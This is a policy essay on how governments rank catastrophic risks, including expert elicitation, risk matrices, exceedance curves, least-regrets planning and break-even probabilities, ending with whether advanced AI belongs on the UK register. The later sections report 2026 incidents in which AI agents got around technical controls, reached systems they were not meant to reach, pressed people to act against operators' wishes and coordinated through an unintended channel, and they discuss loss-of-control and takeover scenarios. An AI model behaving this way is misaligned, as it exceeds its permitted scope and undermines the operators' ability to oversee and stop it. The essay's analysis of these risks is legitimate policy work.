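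Seed questions also cannot test very small probabilities. They show whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges too often, but not whether an estimate of 0.1% should have been 1%. Suppose an expert gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens and the expert looks well calibrated. About 300 such events would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

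Experts' scores on seed questions are therefore good evidence of their accuracy on target questions when the two sets are similar, as with next year's cases of a familiar infection, and weaker evidence as the sets grow less alike. For unprecedented catastrophes, scores can still justify removing experts who are clearly overconfident, but they can't show which of two well-calibrated groups is right when one estimates 0.38% and the other 3%.

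### Is a documented range better than a category?

Defenders of elicitation can accept all this and argue that officials will rely on someone's judgement anyway. Placing a risk in a matrix cell also requires a judgement, usually with no record of who made it, what they assumed or who disagreed. A documented range at least shows how uncertain the figure is and gives later officials something to correct. Before Covid-19, for example, Britain's health department dropped its experts' warning about diseases worse than SARS, and a published elicitation would have made the omission much easier to notice.

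The reply is convincing only if officials keep the range. If they reduce it to one number, their method of combining the forecasts can matter more than anything the experts said. The average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is about 1.5%. Neither figure matches what a typical member of either group believes.

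Officials can often act without deciding whether the sceptical or the concerned experts are right. A safety inspection that is worth its cost at the sceptics' probability is also worth it at any higher one. The disagreement matters for expensive measures that are justified only if the concerned group is nearer the truth. For these, the record of each side's reasons is more useful than any average of their probabilities.

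## Ranking risks with less weight on likelihood

When experts can't agree on a probability, officials can rank risks using methods that depend less on it. Three imaginary risks show how the main methods differ. The first is a river flood, whose likelihood planners can estimate from long records. The second is a failure of the national electricity grid, for which they have engineering models and a few foreign blackouts to study. The third is an accident with a new kind of control software that runs waterworks, power stations and hospital equipment, and nothing like it has ever happened. The table gives the chance that each risk causes a disaster with a given death toll within five years.

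| Death toll | River flood | Grid failure | Technological accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The figures for the accident are the middle of a wide range. Some experts would divide them by ten, and others would multiply them by ten.

Suppose planners use the 500-death flood, the 5,000-death grid failure and the 50,000-death accident as their reasonable worst-case scenarios. On the UK scales, the flood scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the grid failure 3 and 5, and the accident 1 and 5. If planners add the two scores, the grid failure comes first with 8, the flood second with 7 and the accident last with 6.

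### Impact and preparedness

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The academy consulted more than 130 stakeholders in departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies, and studied 17 cases from industry and government. The fifth of the 13 recommendations in its report, *Building resilience* (2023), is that likelihood should not be the main factor in setting priorities, because assessors can't estimate it with much confidence for every risk. Decisions should instead depend on impact and on preparedness, which covers prevention, mitigation, response and recovery.

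The first annex describes how officials could build a whole assessment on this idea:

1. They collect data, bring in outside experts and responders, and map how risks and response plans depend on one another.
2. They write several scenarios for each risk. For a flood, these might differ in location, duration, depth and knock-on failures.
3. They assess the impact of each risk before any mitigation, using a common list of consequences such as deaths, displaced people and lost power. They also identify the groups that would suffer most.
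4. They rate preparedness in two parts. Departments work together to rate it for the consequences that many risks share, and each risk's owner rates it for the consequences specific to that risk.
5. They plot impact against preparedness and look first at risks with high impact and low preparedness.

Suppose assessors rate preparedness from 1 to 5 and give the flood 4, the grid failure 2 and the accident 1. The annex has no formula for combining the scores, but one option is to subtract preparedness from impact. The gap is then 4 for the accident, 3 for the grid failure and 0 for the flood, which moves the accident from last place to first.

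One advantage is that officials can change preparedness. If they spend money on a risk, its position on the chart should move by the next assessment, and if it doesn't, they can ask why. The Royal Academy of Engineering acknowledged that likelihood remains useful for frequent events with good data, and for risks that need capabilities nobody can expand quickly, since planners have to decide in advance which of those to build. It also acknowledged that officials would need to make sure likely risks didn't lose funding just because the country was ready for them. The reviewers tested the approach on flooding, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency. Flooding is among the risks with the best likelihood estimates, so the test provides little evidence of how the approach would work for an unprecedented catastrophe.

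The strongest objection is that preparedness may be as hard to measure as likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggests the Global Health Security Index as a possible model for measuring it. According to Hilton, the 2019 edition of that index rated the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, though it found significant weaknesses in every country. Covid-19 arrived within months, and Britain had planned for a different kind of pandemic. Assessors can rate preparedness only for consequences they have thought of, which is a serious problem for unprecedented accidents.

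The government has adopted the less radical recommendations, at least in part, and kept likelihood on the matrix.

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately | The 2023 register dropped them, and a separate analysis followed in 2025 |
| Use a range of scenarios | Entries describe variations, and a review of the method is considering multiple scenarios |
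| Review risks when they need it, not on a fixed cycle | Officials now update risks on a rolling basis |
| Involve more outside experts | Five advisory groups were meeting by July 2025, with three more planned |
| Review secrecy | The 2023 edition declassified more information than any before it |
| Put impact and preparedness ahead of likelihood | The 2026 matrix still plots likelihood against impact |
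| Pilot the alternative approach | Work on a pilot had begun by July 2025 |

The review was one of several influences on the 2023 changes. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* also credits a House of Lords inquiry. In January 2025, the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the government's progress and said it would support the pilot. That July, the UK Government reported that it was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on the pilot's method. A year later, the Cabinet Office did not mention the pilot in its summary of progress on assessing risk.

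The UK Government has reasons to keep ranking risks by likelihood and consequence. In its March 2022 response to the Lords inquiry, it described using a single, consistent method for malicious and non-malicious risks as a strength of the assessment. Officials also already measure preparedness separately, in the National Capabilities Assessment. For the 2026 assessment, the Cabinet Office says, they examined 23 response capabilities, and a dedicated team challenged the findings for the first time. The results are internal, so readers of the register can't compare them with the matrix. The assessment also measures readiness against planning assumptions, which come from scenarios already on the list of risks.

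### Exceedance curves and ranked expected losses

Another approach keeps probability but stops forcing each risk into one cell. An exceedance curve is a graph of the probability that harm exceeds each possible level. To draw one, analysts estimate the chance of several sizes of disaster and add them up from the largest downwards. The imaginary risks give these points:

| Chance over five years of at least | River flood | Grid failure | Technological accident |
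|---|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 deaths | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 50,000 deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The ranking depends on how large a disaster the reader is worried about. The flood is the most likely to kill at least 500 people, the grid failure is the most likely to kill at least 5,000, and only the accident could kill 50,000. A matrix can't show this because it records only one scenario for each risk.

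Analysts who want a single ranking can multiply each death toll by its probability and add the results for each risk. The expected loss is 80 deaths for the grid failure, 56 for the accident and 20 for the flood, so the accident moves above the flood. This method also avoids the range compression and rank reversal that a matrix can produce.

The method needs more probabilities than a matrix does, and every figure for the accident is a guess. The accident's expected loss could be anywhere from 5.6 to 560 deaths, so it could rank last or far ahead of the others. It would rank first if its probabilities were about 43% higher than the middle estimate, a small change when the experts differ by a factor of 100. An official who treated the low, middle and high estimates as equally likely would get an average of about 207 deaths and rank the accident first. Hilton reports that risk assessors in the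 private sector warn against relying too heavily on cost-benefit analysis to set priorities, because it can give a false impression of precision.

Analysts can reduce this problem by drawing a band for each risk instead of a line. The flood's band would be narrow and the accident's very wide. Where the bands overlap, analysts can't rank the two risks from the data. This approach is more accurate, though less convenient for a minister who wants a list.

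### Strength-of-knowledge ratings

Analysts report a strength-of-knowledge rating beside a probability to show how good the evidence behind it is. The rating is typically strong, moderate or weak. It is strong if the data are plentiful and reliable, the assumptions are reasonable, experts agree and scientists understand how the event happens. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, and moderate in between. The 3% for the flood would be rated strong, the 1.5% for the grid failure moderate and the 0.1% for the accident weak.

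Following a 2012 government review of rare but severe risks, Hilton similarly recommended that Britain pair a numerical probability with a score for the quality of the evidence. British assessors rate their confidence in each score, but the overall matrix leaves these ratings out.

Denmark's Emergency Management Agency does not rate its knowledge, according to Taarup (2025) in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*. The agency publishes the profile every three or four years and recommends it to public authorities and other organisations as a starting point for planning. For the 2022 edition, experts from about 15 government bodies gave their views on threats that could plausibly occur within five years, and the agency compared and rated the threats. Taarup coded the text to trace how expert opinion became an official rating.

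Experts decide what information to pass on, the agency decides what to use, and the organisations that read the profile decide which threats matter to them. Doubts at one stage don't reach the next. Taarup found that expert opinions tended to be more accurate for frequent events, such as extreme weather and animal disease, and more speculative for space weather, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Readers of the profile can't tell which kind of opinion they are relying on. In an edition it wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency also rated the consequences of highly virulent diseases as by far the most extreme, which Taarup sees as a sign of bias towards whatever is most prominent at the time.

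Taarup concludes that some threats may be over- or under-represented. The study is an interpretation of one document, and it doesn't show that any particular threat had the wrong rating. Its narrower point, that readers can't tell whether a threat is misrated without a rating of the evidence, is still convincing.

The main weakness of these ratings is that they don't determine what officials should do. Suppose planners adopt a rule that weak knowledge raises a risk by one likelihood band. The accident then scores 7 and ties with the flood. If the rule raises it by two bands, it scores 8 and ties with the grid failure. Nothing in the rating justifies one rule over the other. The best use of a weak rating is probably to justify commissioning research, but planners still have to decide how to act in the meantime.

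### Starting from what could fail

Vulnerability-based planning starts from the services a society depends on instead of a list of hazards. Planners ask how long people could manage without each service, what it needs to work, and whether any single failure would stop it. They then fix the worst weaknesses, whatever event might expose them.

Suppose a city hospital has enough generator fuel for one day. The flood would cut its mains power for three days and the grid failure for five. Nobody knows how long the technological accident would cut it. Planners can still see, without any estimate of likelihood, that one day's fuel is too little. If they rank the risks by the length of the power cut, the grid failure comes first and the flood second, but the accident cannot be ranked because the length of its power cut is unknown.

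Hilton describes a shift in the private sector towards rating risks by their scale and by the firm's vulnerability to them. Such ratings don't depend on a time period, so assessors needn't choose between two years and five. In UK Parliament's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the Lords committee similarly favoured general resilience over forecasting and mitigating separate risks. ICPEM, a British institute for civil protection and emergency management, criticises the 2023 register for discussing vulnerability without treating it as the major component of risk. In ICPEM's view, the register is mostly a list of hazards and threats.

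Like generic capabilities, this approach is well suited to surprises. But every system has more weaknesses than planners can fix. Three days of fuel would cover the flood and five would cover the grid failure, but whether the hospital should store enough for a month depends on how likely a month-long power cut is. A new technology might also harm people directly, without interrupting any service on the planners' list.

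### Choosing measures that do well in every scenario

The remaining method ranks measures instead of risks. Planners describe several possible futures, estimate how each measure would perform in each one, and look for a measure that never performs badly. The Royal Academy of Engineering calls this least-regrets planning and cites the operator of Britain's electricity system, which published four scenarios for energy up to 2050 and used them to inform investment in the network. The scenarios differed in the speed of decarbonisation and the amount of social change. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which officials can adapt to different rates of sea level rise. This flexibility works best when a hazard develops slowly enough to monitor.

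Suppose a government has £40 million and can afford one of four measures. The table shows how many lives each would save if a given disaster happened.

| Measure | Flood (500 deaths) | Grid failure (5,000) | Accident (50,000) | Expected lives saved over five years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barriers | 400 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10,000 |
| Equipment to restart the grid | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 45 | 10,000 |
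| Hospital generators and fuel | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 35 | 8,000 |
| Manual shut-offs for the new software | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 3,000 |

A measure's regret in a scenario is how many more lives the best measure for that scenario would save. The generators, for example, have a regret of 300 in the flood, 1,000 in the grid failure and 8,000 in the accident. The formal version of the method, minimax regret, selects the measure with the smallest maximum regret. Here it selects the manual shut-offs, although they save the fewest lives on average at the middle estimate.

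An official who used "robust" more loosely would probably choose the generators. They save at least a fifth as many lives as the best measure in every scenario, while each of the others saves nobody in two of the three. Both choices follow from sensible readings of the same idea, so a promise to follow a least-regrets approach does little to determine which measure officials will choose until they say how they will measure regret.

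A more serious fault of minimax regret is that the most extreme scenario tends to decide the answer. If a planner added an accident that killed five million people, along with a measure that would save a million of them, that measure would rank first, however unlikely the accident. The method cannot give less weight to far-fetched scenarios, so planners have to keep them off the list, which requires judging how plausible each scenario is.

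### The probability hidden in a budget

All these methods give different orders for the same risks.

| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Likelihood plus impact | Grid failure, flood, accident |
| Impact minus preparedness | Accident, grid failure, flood |
| Expected loss, middle estimate | Grid failure, accident, flood |
| Chance of at least 500 deaths | Flood, grid failure, accident |
| Weak knowledge raises likelihood by one band | Grid failure, then flood and accident tied |
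| Known days of lost power | Grid failure, flood, accident unranked |

The hardest objection, which applies to every method that leaves likelihood out, is that any division of a limited budget implies a judgement about probability. Suppose officials choose the manual shut-offs over the equipment to restart the grid because the country is less prepared for the accident. The shut-offs would save 10,000 lives in an accident, and the restart equipment would save 3,000 in a grid failure that has a 1.5% chance of happening. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the shut-offs are the better choice only if the accident has a chance of at least 0.45%, which is four and a half times the middle estimate. The officials have acted as if they believed the higher figure, but nobody can challenge it because they never wrote it down.

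Officials might also want to avoid the very worst outcomes, even if that means saving fewer lives on average, or feel a special duty to people in flood-prone towns. These are good reasons to depart from the calculation, but they make it harder to work out what likelihood the officials assumed, because an outsider can't tell whether they thought the accident was likely or dreaded it more.

Even the Royal Academy of Engineering's proposal requires some judgment of likelihood. It covers risks "with a non-zero likelihood", which includes nearly everything imaginable, so someone still has to decide which accidents are worth assessing, as officials now do through the register's entry rules.

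### Break-even probabilities

The best reply to this objection is that officials often need to know only whether the probability is above the level at which a measure becomes worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (lives saved if the disaster happens × value of saving one life)

Suppose the government would spend £2 million to save a life. The shut-offs cost £40 million and would save 10,000 lives in an accident, a benefit worth £20 billion. The break-even probability is £40 million ÷ £20 billion, or 0.2% over five years. The experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, so the shut-offs are worth buying on some estimates and not on others. Officials still have to make a judgement, but they only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, and they can ask an expert panel that question.

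Other measures are worth their cost at every estimate in the range. Suppose hospitals and waterworks could practise switching to manual control for £1 million, and this would save 6,000 lives in an accident. The break-even probability is about 0.008%, which is below the lowest estimate.

On the figures above, the hospital generators would save an average of 33 lives over five years in floods and grid failures, worth £66 million against a cost of £40 million. They would be worth buying even if the accident were impossible, so their protection against it costs nothing extra. This is the strongest argument for preparing for shared consequences, but it depends on the estimated probability of the grid failure. If that probability were half as high, the familiar risks alone would no longer justify the cost.

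Cheap preparation can be worthwhile even for extremely unlikely disasters. Hilton gives the example of a volcanic eruption, expected about once in 100,000 years, that could stop all global food production. Researchers have suggested stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that can feed on wood and then be eaten. If each life is valued at £2 million, a stockpile that would save a million lives in Britain would be worth up to £20 million a year.

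A measure's break-even probability depends as much on how well it works as on its cost. If the drills saved 600 lives instead of 6,000, their break-even probability would rise to about 0.08%, and the sceptics would have good reason to object. Nobody can test a measure against an accident that has never happened, so its effectiveness may be as uncertain as the accident's probability.

Break-even figures also show which measures are worth funding, but not which to fund first. If ten measures pass and the budget covers four, officials need probabilities again to compare the margins by which each one passes. They can at least publish the break-even figure for each measure they plan to fund, so that critics who think the accident is less likely than that figure can object before the money is spent.

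## Advanced AI in the same register as floods

The UK's 2026 risk matrix includes river flooding but not advanced AI. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, so AI has no likelihood or impact score, and officials consider it mainly as something that worsens listed emergencies such as cyber attacks. But if people lost control of an AI system, it could cause a sudden emergency, much like the others on the matrix.

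### Where British officials put AI

In its 2025 analysis of chronic risks, the UK Government spends four pages on AI. It concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models and describes harms such as biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and a smaller tax base. Looking further ahead, it is unsure how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on limits to misuse. It lists seven examples of risks that AI could affect. Two of them, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, are acute. The second is included because AI might help someone design a biological weapon.

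The entry doesn't mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight with no clear way to restore it. Its closest remark is that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of this Parliament, which can run until 2029.

Officials do have loss-of-control scenarios, but they keep them outside the national register. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next national register would include them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) answered for the Cabinet Office that AI was a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered the full range of AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't describe those scenarios or give any scores. The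 new national register came out in July, and in the accompanying guide the UK Government still listed AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk.

Another minister, Narayan (2026), gave similarly general answers in March. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects on society and national security. Asked whether risk modelling for the most advanced systems was adequate, Narayan did not say yes or no, but pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such systems.

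Government activity increased in the autumn after several incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that it would work on how to respond to serious incidents with agents and how organisations could identify and report near misses. It would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to better protect essential services against loss of control. Narayan (2026) said the same day, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the prime minister had given him, as AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. None of the main measures announced that day would put AI on the matrix.

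The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories to decide which legal duties apply to them, including what a company must do before selling a product. These categories don't give emergency planners a scenario or a probability.

### AI beside asteroids and supervolcanoes

The United States has officially compared AI with natural catastrophes. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of risks to human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, did the work at a research centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards and estimates their likelihood "where feasible". The researchers decided that this was not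 feasible for AI.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Good near-term temperature forecasts, less certain later |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
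| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The assessment uses "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model to use, which probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. It applies the term to most of the six hazards. It found enough evidence to conclude that a global catastrophe was very unlikely only for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Other hazards are therefore hard to score too, though AI has the weakest evidence of the six.

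Willis and colleagues did not build the assessment around probabilities because they expected even structured elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They also thought a single ranking of such different hazards would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. They then charted the quality of evidence against the geographic extent of the harm, rather than using a matrix of likelihood and impact.

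The American scale for deaths also differs greatly from the British one, with categories running from "millions or fewer" to billions or more. A British river flood would fall in the lowest American category, and any event in the higher ones would get the top British score.

They think the main danger of AI is that it could make nuclear war, pandemics or infrastructure failures more likely or more severe, either because someone misuses it or because it fails in ways that people can't easily detect. This is close to the British view. They also considered the chance of an AI takeover over a century unknowable, and found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years.

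That last finding is weaker than it sounds. If little evidence of any kind exists, researchers should expect to lack compelling evidence for a takeover whether or not one is possible. The two works cited for the claim concern AI consciousness and whether language models' abilities really appear suddenly, neither of which settles whether people could lose control of an AI system. Willis and colleagues also wrote before the incidents of 2026. They described takeover scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. That is still true of the catastrophe itself, but some of the steps that might lead to it now have an empirical basis.

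American interest in the subject continued in 2026. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting at which two members of Congress and outside experts discussed warning signs of more autonomous AI and "no-regrets" preparations for misuse and loss of control. At RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts on which laws and policies would best reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The possible harms included loss of human control, cyber attacks and biological weapons. Both projects focused on measures, which officials can compare without first agreeing on a probability.

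### A flood and an AI incident, step by step

A fair comparison needs an AI scenario as specific as the flood scenario. Suppose a company gives several hundred AI agents a long task and leaves them to work. The agents get into outside systems that nobody meant them to reach and damage software that hospitals, payment firms and water companies share. The company shuts down the agents it knows about but can't tell whether it has found them all. Services fail in several regions for two weeks. The scenario is invented, but its first steps resemble real incidents from 2026 that did far less harm.

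| Step | River flood | Loss of control of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Two weeks of rain, then defences overtopped at night in a large urban area | Two weeks of failures in shared software, with agents possibly still active |
| Period | Five years | Five years under the present rules, since nobody intends the harm |
| Likelihood | 1–5%, checked against river records | No record to check against |
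| Impact | 4 | Probably 4, but 5 for a much worse version |
| Owner | Environment department, with the Environment Agency leading the response | Several bodies share the work |
| Warning | At least three days | Possibly none |
| Response | Barriers, pumps and over 100 specialist rescue teams | Under development |

#### Scenario and impact

Assessors could write the AI scenario and score most of its impact with the methods they already use. They can estimate what happens to a hospital without its computers, whatever caused the failure. The 2026 register includes a close parallel, a new entry called "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. It has the same impact score as river flooding (4) and a likelihood one band higher (5–25%). A single recent outage helped officials to write and score that entry, so a risk with a short record can still be placed on the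 matrix.

In the AI incident, unlike in an ordinary outage, agents that are still running might interfere with repairs or cause new damage, which makes the length of the disruption harder to estimate. The Cabinet Office expects the effects of a major flood to last more than two years, but people can see when the water has gone.

Scoring becomes very difficult when assessors have to choose the reasonable worst case, which is supposed to exclude highly unlikely versions of the risk. For a river, they can use rainfall records and the shape of the catchment to decide which floods are too extreme. For AI, the possible versions range from a two-week outage to people permanently losing power over their future, and nobody has data to show where "highly unlikely" begins. Assessors would score the risk 4 if their worst case is the outage and 5 if it is anything much worse.

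#### Period and likelihood

A five-year period works for assessing river floods because their likelihood usually changes little over five years, but AI changes much faster. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the trend continued, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. Longer tasks don't translate directly into a higher risk of disaster, but an assessor who estimates a five-year probability for AI is implicitly forecasting systems that nobody has built.

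The government's reason for assessing malicious risks over two years also applies to AI, even when nobody intends harm. Officials could fix this part of the problem by basing the period on how fast a risk changes rather than on whether it is malicious.

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is hard to score. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is fortunately little empirical evidence on which to base a probability, so experts often rely on their best guesses. The AI experts' forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply a likelihood score of 2.

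A newer panel was far more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming that current trends continue. A 10% chance would score 4. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, which would score 5. The risks surely overlap, so the experts' answers imply a chance somewhere between the two figures.

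The newer panel also set a lower bar for a catastrophe, giving as examples more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. If Britain bore about 3% of a $100 billion loss, roughly its share of the world economy, the cost would be between £2 billion and £3 billion, which is an impact of 4, the same as the flood. A headline about a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI might therefore describe an event that, in Britain, would be no worse than a disaster already on the matrix.

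None of these figures is an estimate for the software scenario. Assessors would have to ask a new panel about that specific event, and the panel would have no record of past events on which to base its answer. The assessors could still enter a likelihood score, but no available evidence could show that a 2 was better than a 4, a problem the other steps don't have.

#### Owner, warning and response

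Responsibility for AI risk is still changing, while flooding has an established chain of responsibility. In March 2026 Narayan answered questions about AI for the science department, but by September he was making statements for the Cabinet Office. The October announcement came jointly from the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital and culture. This unsettled responsibility isn't a fault in the matrix, because a clear decision by the prime minister could settle who owns the risk.

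Whoever owned the entry would still depend on private companies for evidence. The Environment Agency can measure a river, but much of the evidence about how an AI agent behaves comes from the company that built or ran it, often in another country. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for dealing with AI risks, while users and other affected people were most vulnerable to them.

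Flood forecasters can give three days' notice because they can watch the rain and predict when the river will rise. The October announcement warned that a major incident with agents could be "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Any warning of such an incident would depend on somebody monitoring the agents at the time. Tests of what new models can do could give officials a different kind of warning, perhaps months ahead. Officials could use the results to justify preparations, but not to tell a hospital which night to switch to paper records.

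The response capability is at an early stage. Narayan reported that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving agents. He didn't say how the money would be split. The government is also using AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Two pilots have helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and these fixes should help against human attackers as well as agents.

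Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because they thought the possible pathways to a global catastrophe were too uncertain to plan for. That is reasonable for a takeover, but it doesn't apply to the software scenario. Responders could isolate affected systems, withdraw the agents' access and restore clean copies of the software without knowing why the agents misbehaved. They could also rehearse, because they would know in advance what they had to protect.

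### What the incidents of 2026 add

Several AI agents went beyond what their operators intended in 2026. Narayan told Parliament in September about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Some agents got around technical controls, reached real systems they weren't supposed to reach, or tried to get people to do things the operators hadn't intended. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant them to use.

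All of these incidents happened in testing or development. Operators had sometimes lowered the safeguards on purpose, misconfigured the test environment or set an impossible task. Some models treated their environment as a simulation because testers had told them it was one. Narayan concluded that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that every affected organisation had met the cyber security standards in its jurisdiction, so those standards were not enough to keep the agents out.

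The companies and the government explain the incidents somewhat differently. Narayan stressed weak controls. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined. The difference matters for forecasting because better test environments should make such incidents rare if poor configuration was the whole cause, but the same thing could happen outside testing if the models' behaviour was part of the cause.

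According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's four cases and the AI Security Institute's own incident bring the total to 24, although the cases vary in kind and seriousness.

The 24 incidents should not be treated as an annual rate. Companies choose what to look for and what to publish, so a careful company may report more incidents than a careless one. Better monitoring could also raise the count even if agents were behaving better. To calculate a rate, analysts would need to know how many tasks agents carried out, since 24 incidents in 100,000 tasks would be much more worrying than 24 in 100 million. The systems also change every few months, so incidents from May might be a poor guide to the agents in use by December.

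Even with a complete count of small incidents, analysts couldn't determine the rate of large ones. Suppose they knew of 25 incidents in a year that each caused at least £100,000 of damage, and the damage followed a power law. If they estimated a tail exponent of 1, the 95% range from 25 events would be about 0.6 to 1.4. The table shows what this range implies for an incident that causes more than £1 billion of damage, assuming 25 incidents continue to happen each year.

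| Tail exponent | Chance that one incident exceeds £1 billion | Chance of at least one in five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 250 | 39% | 5 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.03% | 1 |

The same 25 incidents are compatible with both the highest and the lowest likelihood scores. The real evidence is weaker than in this example, because nobody has published comparable damage figures for the 2026 incidents, and a disaster might not be a larger version of the same kind of event. The extrapolation here is from damage of £100,000 to damage 10,000 times as large, which is much further than hydrologists extrapolate.

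The incidents are much better evidence about how a disaster could start. Before them, an assessor drawing a fault tree for loss of control had to guess whether agents would get past technical controls or coordinate without permission. Both have now happened, at least in testing, which makes the early branches of the tree more credible. The later branches, such as whether responders could stop the agents before serious harm, remain almost as uncertain as before.

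The planned work on near misses could improve the evidence if reports state which safeguards were on, how long the agent ran before anybody noticed, how it was stopped and how many similar tasks went well. The AI Security Institute set a helpful precedent when it detected an incident of its own, stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Private companies have more reason to keep quiet, so a legal duty to report would probably produce a more complete record than voluntary disclosure.

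### Should AI stay off the matrix?

The government currently keeps AI among the chronic risks. It argues that AI's effects are spread over many years and many parts of society, so one scenario with one probability would describe them badly. Jarvis added that officials keep the register's scenarios under review to make sure they are the most suitable for emergency planning. The list also has to stay short enough for emergency planners to use. Existing entries in the matrix can capture the amplification that worries Willis and colleagues, since the owner of the cyber attack risk has to explain how AI affects it.

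This works well for most of the harms in the chronic entry. A shrinking tax base does not call for an emergency response, and a criminal's use of AI to break into a bank can be assessed like any other bank break-in. Loss of control fits much less well. The entries for cyber attacks rely on assessors judging an attacker's intent and capability, but an AI agent that exceeds its instructions may have no attacker behind it. No single risk owner is clearly required to consider that case.

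The chronic label also conflicts with the government's own definitions. A major incident with AI agents, as the Cabinet Office describes it, would be a sudden event needing an emergency response, so it would count as acute. Officials can apply both labels to AI, as they can to animal disease.

There are good reasons to add an acute AI scenario to the register, as Mohamed's question suggested. An entry would give hospitals, water companies and local planners something definite to prepare for. The outside experts who review the register would see the scenario, and the government would have to name an owner for it. If it scored 5 for impact, the Cabinet Office would have to write a plan for taking over the response.

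The best argument against an acute entry is that its likelihood score would be a guess that appeared as reliable as the flood score beside it. Organisations might take a low score as official reassurance, and critics could fairly question the basis for a high one. The choice of scenario could also mislead. Before Covid-19, planners prepared for influenza and missed the need for contact tracing. An AI entry about failing software might similarly draw attention away from risks such as AI agents that deceive people or move money.

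Officials could avoid the first problem by describing the scenario without plotting it. The 2026 guide seems to offer a precedent. It lists a conventional attack on the UK mainland among the country's most significant risks, but gives it no matrix number and refers readers to a chapter of the full register. An AI entry could work the same way, with an impact score, a range of expert estimates and a plain statement that the evidence on likelihood is weak. Several variations would reduce the second problem but couldn't remove it.

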